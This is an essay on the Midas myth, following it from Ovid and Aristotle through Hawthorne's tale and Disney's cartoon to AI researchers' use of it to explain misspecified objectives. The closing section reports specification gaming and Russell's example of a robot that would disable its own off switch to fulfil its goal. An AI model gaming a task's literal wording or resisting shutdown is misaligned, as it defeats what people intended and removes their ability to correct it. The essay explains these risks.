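# Hawthorne's "The Golden Touch" and the Midas story as a parable of misspecified wishes

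## The ancient Midas and Hawthorne's tale of 1852

Midas, in Greek and Roman myth, is a king of Phrygia, in what is now Turkey. The god Dionysus owes him a favour, and Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. He gets exactly what he asked for and can no longer eat. The American novelist Nathaniel Hawthorne retold the myth for children in *The Golden Touch*, part of a book dated 1852 on its title page. He gave the king a little daughter, Marygold, who turns to gold when her father kisses her. No known ancient version has this scene, but many later tellers have kept it, though Disney's 1935 cartoon has no daughter.

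Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use the myth to explain how a machine could do exactly what someone told it to and still ruin what that person wanted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the King Midas problem. The researchers' versions of the myth often include a daughter or other relatives.

The general term for Midas's mistake is a *misspecified objective*, a stated goal that leaves out or distorts something the person stating it cares about. Suppose the manager of a help line wants callers to get their problems solved, but pays staff according to how short they keep their calls. Staff can meet the stated goal perfectly by hanging up early, without breaking any rule. The fault is in the goal, which rewards short calls whether or not problems get solved. Call length is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in that people pursue in place of what they want. Pursuing a proxy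 does little harm while it and the real aim improve together, as call length and problem-solving may well do at first, but the damage starts when people push hard on the proxy alone.

By this definition Midas misspecifies his wish in every version, since he cares about eating and forgets to say so. The versions differ on what else he forgets, who warns him, whether he recovers and why he wanted the gold.

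### Ovid's cure and Aristotle's starvation

The Roman poet Ovid gives the longest ancient telling in the *Metamorphoses*, which Brookes More translated into English verse in 1922. Silenus, the drunken old foster-father of Bacchus (the Roman name for Dionysus), wanders away from the god. Phrygian countryfolk capture him and bring him to Midas, who recognises him as a friend, feasts him for ten days and nights and returns him to Bacchus. The delighted god lets the king choose his own reward. Midas says, "Cause whatsoever I shall touch to change at once to yellow gold." Bacchus agrees, grieving that Midas has chosen harm but not trying to talk him out of it.

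Midas tests the power on a twig, a stone, a clod of earth, some wheat and an apple, and is pleased with the results. Then his servants lay a meal. The bread hardens in his hand, the meat turns to flakes of gold between his teeth, and his watered wine becomes liquid metal in his mouth. Starving and parched, he confesses his fault and begs for pity. Bacchus sends him up the Pactolus, the river that flows past Sardis, to plunge his head and body into the spring at its source. The power passes from the king into the water, and Ovid adds that the fields along the river were still hard and yellow with gold in his own day. Midas learns little from the experience. In the next episode he prefers Pan's piping to Apollo's lyre, and Apollo gives him the ears of an ass.

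Aristotle knew a harsher ending more than three centuries before Ovid. In the first book of the *Politics*, he asks how coin can be wealth if a man may have plenty of it and yet "perish with hunger, like Midas in the fable" (Benjamin Jowett's translation). His brief reference to the story doesn't mention a river or a pardon.

Aristotle is discussing money, and he observes that some people take riches to be only a quantity of coin. A household needs only as much food and as many tools as a good life requires, but those who trade for coin add to their hoard without limit. He thinks the two kinds of acquisition are easy to confuse because both use the same instrument, though one aims at accumulation itself and the other at a further end. He complains that people use even courage, which is meant to inspire confidence, and medicine, which aims at health, to make money. The idea of a proxy was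 therefore attached to Midas by the fourth century BC, since coin stands in for the means of life and Midas has an endless supply of coin but nothing to live on.

Neither Aristotle nor Ovid mentions a daughter.

### The book and its storyteller

Hawthorne told his publisher, James T. Fields, in a letter of May 23, 1851 that he meant to write a book of stories from classical myth within six weeks or two months. Midas came first on his list of six subjects. He would replace the "classic coldness" of the originals with something more Gothic or romantic, purge the "old heathen wickedness" and "put in a moral wherever practicable". He kept to the timetable, dating the preface to *A Wonder-Book for Girls and Boys* July 15, 1851, fifty-three days after the letter. George Parsons Lathrop's *Introductory Note* of 1883 describes a manuscript with scarcely a correction. The book went on sale that November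 with the following year on its title page, so it is dated to both 1851 and 1852.

In the preface, Hawthorne defends the liberties he has taken with these fables. He argues that they belong to no period, and that every age may dress them in its own manners and fill them with "its own morality".

Hawthorne also gave the book a narrator, Eustace Bright, an eighteen-year-old student at Williams College. Eustace tells the six myths to a group of young cousins and their friends at Tanglewood, a country house in Lenox, Massachusetts, and the children respond after each one. Miriam Riverlea, in her entry on *A Wonder-Book for Girls and Boys* for a University of Warsaw project on antiquity in children's culture, reads Eustace as a mouthpiece through whom Hawthorne justifies his revisions. The Midas story is the second of the six, and Eustace tells it in a dell on a bright October day, with yellow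 leaves on the trees.

Hawthorne's narrator admits at the start that Midas's little daughter is someone "whom nobody but myself ever heard of". He says he either never knew her name or has forgotten it, so he chooses to call her Marygold.

The confession is accurate as far as antiquity goes. Riverlea finds no Marygold in Ovid or any other ancient source. Theoi's *Midas*, an online collection of ancient passages in translation, lists two children for the king, both sons. The Roman mythographer Hyginus recounts the wish, the hunger and the bath in a few lines and mentions no child.

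One of the sons has a story close to Hawthorne's. In a collection of parallel tales attributed to Plutarch, the earth opens at the Phrygian city of Celaenae and swallows houses and their occupants. An oracle tells Midas that the chasm will close if he throws in his most precious possession. He throws in gold and silver, but it stays open. His son Anchurus, reasoning that nothing is more precious than a human life, embraces his father and his wife and rides his horse into the abyss, which closes over him. Midas mistakes gold for his most precious possession and loses a child, though the golden touch plays no part in the death. We can only guess whether Hawthorne knew the passage. According to Riverlea, the scholarly work he drew on most was Charles Anthon's *Classical Dictionary*.

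Eustace was wrong on one point, because the Elizabethan playwright John Lyly had already given Midas a daughter in a comedy written around 1590, which F. W. Fairholt included in *The Dramatic Works of John Lilly* (1892). Lyly's Sophronia is a grown princess with more sense than anyone else at court. She scolds the counsellor who talked her father into asking for gold, and sends the courtiers to the temple of Bacchus to pray for his release. She never turns to gold. She is waiting with her ladies when Midas goes to the river, and a character list for Lyly's *Midas* describes her as still busy with his troubles after he returns. Mary Shelley's verse drama on Midas, written in 1820, has no daughter in it. Shelley offered it to children's magazines, but it stayed in manuscript until 1922. The daughter who turns to gold therefore has no known precedent before 1851, though this isn't proof that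 none existed, since nursery tellings leave few traces.

### The wish, the questions and the losses

Hawthorne leaves out Silenus, the feast and the wine. His Midas is counting his treasure in a locked cellar, in the one sunbeam that reaches it, when a smiling young man appears in the light. Hawthorne does not say who he is. The stranger remarks on how much gold there is, learns that the king is not content, and asks, merely out of curiosity, what would satisfy him.

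Midas tries to imagine enough gold. He piles one golden mountain on another in his mind but cannot make them big enough, so he gives up on naming an amount. He says he is tired of collecting, then adds, "I wish everything that I touch to be changed to gold!" He has asked for a process that stops at no quantity, has no exceptions, and applies whether he touches a thing on purpose or by accident.

Before granting this, the stranger asks whether Midas is quite sure that it will satisfy him. "How could it fail?" says Midas. The stranger then asks whether he will never regret it. "What could induce me?" Both are sound questions about an objective, and Midas could have answered either by thinking ahead to breakfast, but he treats them as politeness. The stranger tells him the gift will come at sunrise, which leaves a night for second thoughts, but when Midas wakes he is only afraid that he dreamt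 the whole thing. The older gods were less careful. Ovid's Bacchus grants the wish in silent sorrow. Lyly's Bacchus warns Midas in a Latin tag that he is asking for a punishment instead of a gift, but only after the wish has taken hold, and Midas attributes the warning to drink.

The bedclothes turn to gold with the first sunbeam, and then a bedpost and a curtain tassel. Almost immediately, Midas begins to lose things as well as gain them. He picks up a book, and it becomes a bundle of thin gold plates that nobody can read. His clothes grow heavy. He takes out a handkerchief that Marygold hemmed for him, and her stitches turn to gold thread. He would rather have kept her handiwork as it was, but he decides not to vex himself over a trifle.

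Next Midas puts on his spectacles and cannot see through them. He reflects that every great good brings some small inconvenience, and that Marygold will soon be old enough to read to him anyway. Hawthorne does not comment on this, but Midas is dismissing the loss by counting on his daughter, whom he has most reason to protect.

Midas used to spend hours among his roses for their scent. Now he deliberately destroys them, going from bush to bush to make what he considers improvements, until every flower and bud is gold, "and even the worms at the heart of some of them". The worms are the first living creatures to change, so before he sits down to breakfast Midas has seen, or could have seen, that the touch makes no exception for animals.

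Marygold comes in crying with one of the roses in her hand. She complains that it has no smell and that its petals prick her nose. She is the first person to tell Midas about the harm his wish has done, and he is ashamed to admit that he caused it. He tells her that she can easily exchange a golden rose for an ordinary one. To cheer her up, he has already turned her china bowl to gold, including the painted figures she liked to look at.

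Then the coffee hardens in his mouth. His trout turns into fine goldsmith's work, still showing the marks of the fork. A hot cake and an egg also turn to gold, and when he tries to swallow a potato before it can change, he burns his tongue on metal. Midas wonders how long a man could live on such food, and even begins to doubt that riches are the most desirable thing in the world. But the doubt passes, and he reasons that giving up the touch for a breakfast would be like paying untold millions for a trout and a cup of coffee. "It would be quite too dear," he thinks. He still values everything in gold, even though gold is now the one thing he can get for free.

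Midas is fond of saying that Marygold is worth her weight in gold. She has twice asked him what is the matter, and he has told her nothing useful, so she runs to comfort him and throws her arms about his knees. He bends down and kisses her, almost without deciding to. As he does, he feels that her love is worth a thousand times more than the Golden Touch, but the kiss still turns her into a statue with yellow tears on its cheeks.

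### The stranger's second visit

The stranger comes back and asks how Midas is getting on. When Midas says he is miserable, the stranger expresses surprise and asks, "Have I not faithfully kept my promise with you?" The stranger has kept it, but Midas replies that gold is not everything and that he has lost all that his heart really cared for.

The stranger then asks Midas which is worth more, the Golden Touch or a cup of cold water, then a crust of bread, then Marygold, warm and loving as she was an hour before. Midas chooses the water and the bread, and says he would not have given the dimple in his daughter's chin for the power to turn the whole earth to gold. The first two comparisons cover what Midas loses in Ovid and Aristotle, and the third is Hawthorne's own. In the cellar the day before, the stranger had asked Midas to vouch for his wish as a whole, and Midas gave a confident answer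 that proved wrong. He answers truthfully when the stranger compares the gift with one concrete thing at a time, but the stranger asks these better questions only after Midas has lost all three.

Hawthorne's cure reverses far more than Ovid's. In Ovid, Bacchus takes the power away, but Ovid does not mention the twig or the apple turning back. Hawthorne's Midas must bathe in the river at the bottom of his garden and fill a pitcher with its water, which will restore whatever he sprinkles with it. He begins with Marygold, who splutters, complains about her wet frock and remembers nothing. More than five thousand roses recover too. The only traces left are a sparkle in the river sand and a golden tinge in Marygold's hair, which Hawthorne calls an improvement. A children's story that turns a child to metal needs a remedy of this kind, but it means that Midas suffers for his error for only one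 morning.

### What the gold was for

Hawthorne's second paragraph explains why Midas wants gold, which Ovid never does. The more Midas loved his daughter, Marygold, the more he sought wealth, because he thought the best thing he could do for her was to leave her the largest pile of coins ever heaped up. Gold is a proxy for Marygold's good, and not an absurd one, since parents do provide for their children by saving. Midas pursues it until he turns the daughter he was saving for into gold.

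The rest of the story complicates this reading a little. Hawthorne also calls Midas fonder of gold than of anything else in the world, and leaves unclear whether he loves his daughter even half as much. In the cellar Midas does not mention her. He complains about the labour of collecting gold and asks for what will make him personally happy. If he began the hoard as an inheritance for her, he has stopped thinking of it that way by the time he is offered a wish. People often come to pursue a proxy for its own sake, which is close to Aristotle's complaint about those who mistake the instrument for the end.

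Hawthorne's other large addition is the order of the losses. Midas first loses a book he was not reading, then the use of his spectacles, his garden and his food. Each loss is more serious than the one before, and each is a warning he could have acted on while Marygold was still safe. He weighs each loss separately against an enormous gain and never treats them as evidence that his wish applied to everything he touched.

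Midas also cannot blame the stranger for tricking him. Hawthorne writes that it would have been unreasonable to suspect such a kindly visitor of mischief, and the visitor adds no hidden clause. He delivers what Midas asked for, on time. His broad smile at the wish suggests that he foresees the result, which makes him more a teacher than a mere instrument. He understands the difference between what Midas said and what Midas cares about, and lets him discover it.

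Hawthorne himself draws a different lesson, that the fault was in Midas's heart and the remedy is to become a better man. The stranger blames the king's "avarice" and congratulates him on learning that the most common things, those within everybody's reach, are worth more than the riches people struggle after. The water will work only if Midas uses it earnestly and sincerely, and as he climbs out of the river he feels a cold weight leave his chest. A misspecified objective is a different kind of fault, because a generous person could commit it just as easily by leaving something out.

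Hawthorne's text gives some support to each reading. Midas was greedy, and he believed it when he said he wanted nothing but gold, so one can fairly object that he stated his wish correctly and wished for the wrong thing. However, his displeasure over the handkerchief shows that he cared for Marygold before he lost her, and the stranger tells him that his heart had never wholly turned to gold. His wish therefore left out something he already valued. Hawthorne could hardly have minded the second reading, since he granted every age the right to its own morality.

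### Periwinkle's left forefinger

In the closing scene, beside Shadow Brook, Eustace boasts of his workmanship in Marygold and of how finely he has deepened the moral. He asks whether any of the children would now be so foolish as to want the Golden Touch. A small boy called Sweet Fern asks how much Marygold weighed as a statue. Eustace tells him she weighed at least two thousand pounds, enough to coin into thirty or forty thousand gold dollars.

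Periwinkle, who is ten, would still like the power. She wants to turn things to gold with her right forefinger, provided that her left forefinger can change them back "if the first change did not please me". This condition repairs the wish without requiring better character or foresight from the wisher. With it, Midas could have eaten his breakfast and restored his daughter a moment after he kissed her. It would not have saved the roses, because Midas liked them as gold and Marygold, who did not, had no power to change them back.

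Periwinkle would use her power that afternoon to touch all the golden leaves on the trees and make them green again, so that summer would return at once with no winter in between. She now wants to undo the season's changes as well as her own. Eustace tells her that she is wrong and would do a great deal of mischief. He says that if he were Midas, he would make golden days like this one all year round, but he overlooks that such a year would have no spring.

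## Disney's 1935 cartoon and the spread of the daughter version

In *The Golden Touch*, a ten-minute cartoon that Walt Disney's studio released in 1935, an elf called Goldie has both of the powers Periwinkle wanted, turning things to gold and turning them back, but he gives Midas only the first. The cartoon leaves out Midas's daughter, Marygold, and gives him no other family, so his only companion is a cat.

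### The king, the elf and the cat

The film moves the story to a medieval castle. Midas sits counting his coins and sings to the audience that he cares for neither women nor wine. Anna Mik, writing for the same Warsaw project as Riverlea, notes that the sign above his chamber door reads "In Gold I Trust". Midas wishes aloud that everything he touched would turn to gold. Goldie appears, turns the cat to gold, and claps his hands to change it back.

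Midas offers everything he owns for the golden touch. Goldie refuses the trade and warns him that the power would be a curse. "Fiddlesticks! Give me gold, not advice!" says Midas, and Goldie, looking disgusted, gives him the touch for nothing.

Midas first tries the golden touch on the cat, which runs up a tree in the garden. He turns the tree, its apples and the cat to gold. A critic at The Solute finds the chase unsettling because Midas runs past many other things he could have tested the touch on. He then dances through the garden, turning the flowers, the fountain and the water in the birdbath to gold. He gives himself a gold front tooth, then stands at a mirror and imagines turning the whole universe to gold. His clothes don't change however often he touches them, so he doesn't have to wear a heavy golden suit as Hawthorne's Midas does.

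Then he sits down to a banquet. His throne, napkin and spoon turn to gold, then a grapefruit, a banana, the wine and a roast turkey. "Is the richest king in all the world to starve to death?" he asks his reflection, which becomes a golden skeleton and nods. He runs, meets a golden Grim Reaper, locks himself in his counting room and calls for Goldie. He offers his gold and his kingdom for a hamburger. Goldie asks whether he wants onions, then accepts the offer. The castle vanishes, leaving Midas in a pit in his underwear, with a tin can for a crown. He pokes the hamburger, sees that it doesn't turn to gold, and eats it with delight.

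Disney's Midas never mourns the cat. He repents only because he is afraid of starving, according to an article on the Disney fan site MousePlanet. The versions sold in books and magazines portrayed him more favorably. A rhymed version in *Good Housekeeping* in November 1934 described "a wiser, better, happier king", and in a 1937 hardcover by an uncredited writer, Midas shares his hamburger with the cat.

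Disney's Midas has less excuse than Hawthorne's. Hawthorne's stranger asks two polite questions and never says that the wish will do harm, but Goldie warns Midas outright, just after showing him what the power does to a living animal. As in the older versions, Midas still doesn't consider that his food will turn to gold.

Disney's Midas also gives up far more to be rid of the golden touch. Hawthorne's king has to bathe and be sincere, and he keeps his kingdom and gets his daughter back, whereas Disney's loses everything he has, including the fortune he owned before he met Goldie. He words this second bargain as carelessly as the first, asking for only one hamburger although he is terrified of starving. The cartoon ends before he is hungry again, when he would have no money for another.

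Because the cartoon has no daughter, the harm that matters to Midas falls on Midas himself, as it does in Ovid and Aristotle. The only other creature his wish injures is the cat, which he doesn't consider either before or after he repents.

### The last film Walt Disney directed

United Artists released the cartoon on March 22, 1935, a day after its first showing at Radio City Music Hall in New York. D23, Disney's official fan club, counts it as the fiftieth of the studio's Silly Symphony musical shorts. It is the last film that credits Walt Disney as director. He had stopped directing in 1930 and returned for this one picture.

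Leading animators Norm Ferguson and Fred Moore did most of the drawing between June 1934 and February 1935, with Ferguson handling Midas and Moore handling Goldie. The film cost $35,458.19, about $400 more than *Music Land* and $2,800 more than *The Tortoise and the Hare*, both from the same year. The total wasn't extravagant, though MousePlanet suggests that a film with two main characters and no major effects should have cost less.

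Two of Disney's staff later gave different reasons in their memoirs for his return to directing. David Hand, one of the studio's directors, traced it to a quarrel over *The Flying Mouse* (1934), in which a mouse backs into a thorn. Hand thought the gag was unfunny but staged it as Disney insisted. The preview audience sat in silence. Disney told Hand that he had done it wrong, and soon afterwards decided to direct a picture himself. Jack Kinney attributed the decision to the departure of another director, Burt Gillett, for a rival studio in 1934. Disney could have had both reasons, but the memoirs conflict on how many animators he took. Hand complained that Disney took all ten and left the other directors with beginners, while Kinney remembered only two, sworn to secrecy.

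The animation historian Jim Korkis accepts Kinney's number but corrects Hand's statement that Disney had never directed before. Disney had directed twelve of the studio's sixteen shorts in 1929 alone. Hand wrote half a century after the events, and he had not been at the studio when Disney was directing regularly.

Both men agree that the film flopped. Kinney says the whole staff attended a preview in Glendale and knew better than to discuss it afterwards. He also repeats a story from the director Wilfred Jackson, who brought up *The Golden Touch* years later when Disney was shouting at him. Disney walked out, then put his head back round the door and told Jackson never to mention that picture again.

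Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston, veteran Disney animators, gave more useful reasons in their books. They thought the opening failed to define the king's personality, so the audience could not tell whether the golden touch would be good or bad for him. They also recalled that people at the studio found the line about onions so funny that the film-makers lengthened the scene to leave room for laughter, but nobody in the theatre laughed.

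The first of these complaints fits the plot. Hawthorne introduces Marygold and the rose garden before Midas makes his wish, so his readers know what the king stands to lose. Disney's Midas says he wants nothing but gold, and the audience does not find out that he is wrong until dinner.

Evidence that the cartoon failed outside the studio is harder to find. Readers who commented on Korkis's article asked how anyone could have measured its failure, since people bought tickets for the main feature. One pointed out that licensed comics and other media kept adapting the story into the 1950s, which would be odd if the cartoon had been a disaster.

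### Midas without a daughter, before and after Hawthorne

Disney's 1935 cartoon has no daughter in it, so it cannot have spread the *daughter version*, meaning any telling in which Midas turns his daughter to gold. The standard reference books cannot have spread it either. The 1842 *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, published nine years before Hawthorne wrote his tale, mentions only food and drink among the things the king loses.

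Hawthorne's main American rival was Thomas Bulfinch, whose *Age of Fable* came out in 1855 and became a household guide to mythology. Its Midas chapter follows Ovid closely, from the drunken Silenus to the ass's ears, and includes no child. The book was still being reissued in 1897, when an illustrated Philadelphia edition included a picture of the king making his wish. Generations of readers could therefore have known the story well without hearing of Marygold.

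Some of Hawthorne's contemporaries disliked the liberties he took with the myths. Brian Alderson (2019), in *Classics in Short No.135*, recalls that the English novelist Charles Kingsley found the retellings "distressingly vulgar" and wrote *The Heroes* for his own children in reply. Kingsley retold the stories of Perseus, the Argonauts and Theseus, but not that of Midas.

### Marygold in pictures and schoolbooks

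Hawthorne's book reached London within a year of its first publication, and a German translation appeared later. His American publishers also published a school edition in their Riverside Literature Series, with a mythological index and a pronunciation guide to the names. The only picture for the Midas story in that edition shows the stranger appearing to the king.

An edition of the *Wonder-Book* copyrighted in 1892 has sixty designs by the English artist Walter Crane, including "Midas' Daughter turned to Gold". Another edition also has a picture of the daughter as a statue, with Hawthorne's sentence about it as the caption. A child too young to read Hawthorne could learn the scene from either picture.

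American schoolbooks brought the story to children who had no copy of *A Wonder-Book* at home. *The New McGuffey Fourth Reader*, an early twentieth-century revision in a famous series, reprints the tale, including Marygold. The compiler names Hawthorne as the author and credits the book at the end, so a pupil who read the credit could see that this was one American writer's version.

James H. Fassett's *The Beacon Second Reader* (1914) labels its Midas story "Greek Myth" and does not mention Hawthorne. Fassett wrote for children in their second year of school, and his preface explains that he rearranged and sometimes rewrote his stories to make them simpler. His Midas has a little daughter named Marigold, who turns into a golden statue when her father touches her hair with his lips. Hawthorne's narrator made up that name, so the story almost certainly borrows from Hawthorne. As in Hawthorne's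 version, the gift arrives at sunrise and water from a pitcher undoes it.

Fassett changed the bargain as well. His fairy, a boy with wings on his cap and feet, warns Midas that the gift will not make him happy, and Midas replies, "I will take the risk." When the girl turns to gold, the king begs the fairy to take his lands, his gold and everything else in exchange for her, but the fairy takes only the golden touch. Disney's film, twenty-one years later, has a similar warning and offer, but there is no evidence that anyone at the studio had read Fassett, and both details could easily have been invented independently.

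*A Golden Girl*, a chapter from a children's book of Greek stories, mixes the traditions differently. The plot is mostly Ovid's, with Silenus, Dionysus, the oak branch, the river Pactolus and the ass's ears. In the middle of the ruined dinner, though, Midas sends for his little daughter to comfort him and asks her for a kiss, and she turns to gold, even her teeth. Dionysus tells him to carry her to the river and wash both himself and her. No ancient writer mentions the daughter. The chapter doesn't name her or credit Hawthorne, and a reader who found most of its details in Ovid might reasonably assume that she came from him too.

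### Modern picture books and the missing credit

Some later authors acknowledge their debt to Hawthorne. Kathryn Hewitt's *King Midas and the Golden Touch* (1988) has a portrait of him on its dedication page. Charlotte Craft's 1999 picture book of the same title, illustrated by her mother, Kinuko Y. Craft, opens with a note saying that Hawthorne's retelling inspired the text, according to Publishers Weekly. Kirkus Reviews also named Hawthorne's retelling as the book's source.

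Craft still changed much of the story. Ayelet Peer notes in her entry on the book for the Warsaw project that the daughter is called Aurelia and that Dionysus is absent. Instead, Midas finds an old man asleep in his garden. The man turns into a young man and never says who he is. Midas earns his wish by being kind to him, which restores something of Ovid's opening, where Midas looks after Silenus.

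Acknowledgements like these are uncommon. Riverlea calls Hawthorne's influence on recent retellings "momentous, although not often acknowledged directly", and finds the daughter in numerous children's versions. She is the main character of Annie Sullivan's 2018 young adult novel, *A Touch of Gold*. The children's reading site Starfall calls its *Midas Touch* "an ancient Greek myth", and its opening picture shows a sad girl standing behind the king and his box of coins. According to Riverlea, few children in English-speaking countries now read Hawthorne's book. Most people who know the daughter probably know her from another writer's version.

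*Childhood and the Classics* (2018), Sheila Murnaghan and Deborah H. Roberts's study of myths retold for the young, helps to explain why the daughter lasted. Riverlea quotes them as crediting Hawthorne with presenting myth to children "as entertainment rather than a source of information". A little girl adds a good deal to a story meant to entertain little girls, even though a dictionary entry on Midas would not need her.

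No known study traces the daughter from book to book, so this route is an inference from the books themselves. Some of the links are firm. Craft's book names its source, and Fassett's Marigold almost certainly came from Hawthorne, directly or through another reteller. The unnamed princess of *A Golden Girl* is weaker evidence because she shares only the central scene, which a writer could have taken from a lost nursery version or invented.

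Ovid and Bulfinch follow the golden touch with the story of Midas's ass's ears, which Hawthorne leaves out. The description of Iseult Gillespie's *The myth of King Midas and his golden touch* (2018), a short film for the education channel TED-Ed, presents the gold as the part many people know and the ears as something extra. This hints that Hawthorne's version became the usual one, although Disney's cartoon also omits the ears and could have had the same effect. The cartoon leaves out the daughter too, and a viewer who had learned to read from Fassett at seven in 1914, and was twenty-eight when it came out, may have noticed that she was missing.

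## How Stuart Russell and other AI researchers tell the story

Stuart Russell likes to introduce Midas with a warning from Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discusses programs that learned to play checkers from records of past games. After ten to twenty hours of practice, such a program could beat the person who wrote it.

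Wiener was more worried about giving learning machines serious work. He imagined a man who programs his bottle factory for maximum productivity and is bankrupted by a mountain of bottles he can't sell before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns from war games when to launch a real attack. If the rules for winning the game don't match what the country wants, the machine could win "a nominal victory on points" and destroy the country.

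Wiener's warning concerned machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to intervene. People who use them, he wrote, should make sure that the goal they give the machine is "the purpose which we really desire" and not just "a colorful imitation of it". Speed matters because people usually correct a badly stated goal by watching the results, and Wiener feared that a fast machine would finish before anyone had seen enough to object. Hawthorne's Midas has less excuse, since he sees his book, spectacles and roses turn to gold and carries on.

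### Wiener's own stories

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker credits Wiener with "allusions to stories of the Monkey's Paw, the genie, and King Midas". Wiener's 1960 article includes the first two but not Midas. In W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation for his son's death in a factory. The genie, from the *Arabian Nights*, has vowed to kill whoever frees him. Wiener also uses the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it.

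Wiener tells the same few stories in his books. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he uses the genie and the monkey's paw, though he gives the sum wished for as a hundred pounds. Its index lists Jacobs and the *One Thousand and One Nights* but not Midas. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he argued that magic is dangerous because it is literal-minded. Musa Giuliano (2020), in *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*, lists the tales behind that argument as the golem, the monkey's paw, the sorcerer's apprentice and the jinni.

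Wiener may have mentioned Midas in passing elsewhere, or Pinker may have been remembering Russell. Pinker and Russell both took part in a 2014 online discussion in which Russell mentioned Midas alongside the genie.

"The Monkey's Paw" contains much of what Hawthorne added to Midas, because a parent wishes for money and loses a child. Wiener writes that the father should have said he did not want the £200 if it meant his son's death. But the two wishes go wrong in different ways. The father could not have found the danger of a factory accident by rereading his request for £200, whereas Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, which plainly includes his daughter.

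### Russell's versions

In a discussion on the website Edge, Lanier (2014) argued in *The Myth Of AI* that the algorithms were useful and that the harm came from a quasi-religious mythology around them. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, made a mathematical point and cited three myths.

In the longer extract in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, Russell begins by claiming that the main worry about advanced AI is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By quality, he means how well a decision can be expected to serve the machine's objective. He then writes that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, where the objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

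Suppose a delivery firm scores its route-planning system only on how fast parcels arrive. Fuel and the drivers' sleep don't count towards the score, so the system will give up any amount of either to save one second. The example also shows why Russell says "often" rather than "always". The colour of the vans has no effect on delivery times, so the system has no reason to change it. Problems arise when people care about a variable that the system does sacrifice. Russell calls this the old story of the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice or King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Wiener had written in 1964 that magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". Russell names Midas here without telling his story.

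Midas's relatives appear in Russell's version of the story two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016). Conn interviewed Russell for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. Russell was already calling a wrong objective "the old King Midas problem". He also imagined a robot in the god's place. He said nobody in Midas's position would want it to answer, "OK, boss, you got it." They would want it to ask, "Are you sure? Including your food, drink, and relatives?" The robot would then offer to turn to gold only the things Midas pointed at while saying a magic word.

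Russell's robot reminds Midas of the things he has forgotten in time for him to keep them, but Hawthorne's stranger mentions them only after they are gone.

The best-known version is in Russell's 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*. Russell quotes Wiener's warning and remarks that it "could equally have been said by King Midas". He then tells the myth in about fifteen seconds. Midas asks for everything he touches to turn to gold, which Russell describes as the purpose Midas put into the machine, "so to speak". Then "his food and his drink and his relatives turned to gold", and he "died in misery and starvation". Russell uses "the King Midas problem" to mean stating an objective that doesn't match what we want. He says the modern term is the *value alignment problem*, the problem of making a machine's objectives match human preferences.

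Russell leaves out the river and the pardon. In Ovid and in Hawthorne, the giver removes the golden touch once Midas repents. The omission strengthens Russell's argument, because he goes on to warn that a machine may not let people cancel the goal they gave it. A robot with the fixed goal of fetching coffee has a reason to disable its own off switch, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

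In the podcast interview *The Control Problem of Super-Intelligent AI*, Russell is more explicit about which characters represent the machine. He says that the gods are "like the machine" and answer Midas with "Okay, done." This time the king's food, drink and family turn to gold, and again he dies of misery and starvation. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) describes the same losses and death.

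Russell used Midas again in the first of his 2021 Reith Lectures, an annual BBC series. Tomorrow's Company's *Guilty* (2021), a short post written the following week, describes Midas "gasping for food or drink" and then the apprentice drowning. The post doesn't mention Midas's relatives, but it covers the myth in two sentences and could easily have left them out.

Russell (2022) makes the same argument in *If We Succeed* with a genie instead of Midas. The genie grants three wishes, and the third is always to undo the first two. Other writers also group these stories together. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* includes the golem and Tithonus, who receives immortality without youth and withers away.

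### Bostrom, Hadfield-Menell and DeepMind

The philosopher Nick Bostrom included Midas's daughter in his version of the story before Russell mentioned relatives to Conn. In Bostrom's 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Midas touches his daughter and then his food, and both turn to gold. Bostrom doesn't say what happens to the king afterwards. Hawthorne's stranger drew a lesson about greed from the story. For Bostrom, it also shows what can happen when people give a powerful optimising process a badly specified goal.

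Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who worked with Russell at Berkeley, told the Midas story in a 2017 blog post, *Cooperatively Learning Human Values*. In his version, Midas gets his wish after meeting a satyr and enjoys it until he hugs his daughter and she turns into a golden statue. The satyr resembles Ovid's Silenus, whom Hawthorne left out, but the daughter resembles the one in Hawthorne's story. Three years later, *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a mathematical paper on incomplete objectives by Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang, opened with a version that has no daughter and in which Midas starves to death.

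*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), by researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, gives the mildest version of the story. The king soon finds that "even food and drink turn to metal in his hands", and the account ends there, without a daughter, a death or a cure. The myth introduces the term *specification gaming*, which means behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of a task without achieving what was intended. The next example is a student who copies someone else's homework to get the right answers without learning anything. Midas corresponds to the teacher in this comparison, because he set the task and suffers when it is carried out to the letter.

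| Teller | Year | What turns to gold | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, on Edge | 2014 | Not stated | Not told |
| Bostrom | 2015 | Daughter, food | Not told |
| Russell, to Conn | 2016 | Food, drink and relatives, in a warning | The robot proposes a safer wish |
| Russell, TED talk | 2017 | Food, drink, relatives | Midas dies in misery and starvation |
| Hadfield-Menell | 2017 | Daughter | She becomes a statue |
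| Russell, *Human Compatible* | 2019 | Food, drink, family | Midas dies in misery and starvation |
| Krakovna and colleagues | 2020 | Food, drink | Not told |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | 2020 | Food | Midas starves |

### A mixture of Hawthorne and Aristotle

None of these writers names Hawthorne when telling the story. The daughter in Bostrom's and Hadfield-Menell's versions probably still comes from him, since she appears in many children's books but in no ancient version. Either man could have included her without having read Hawthorne or known that the scene was his.

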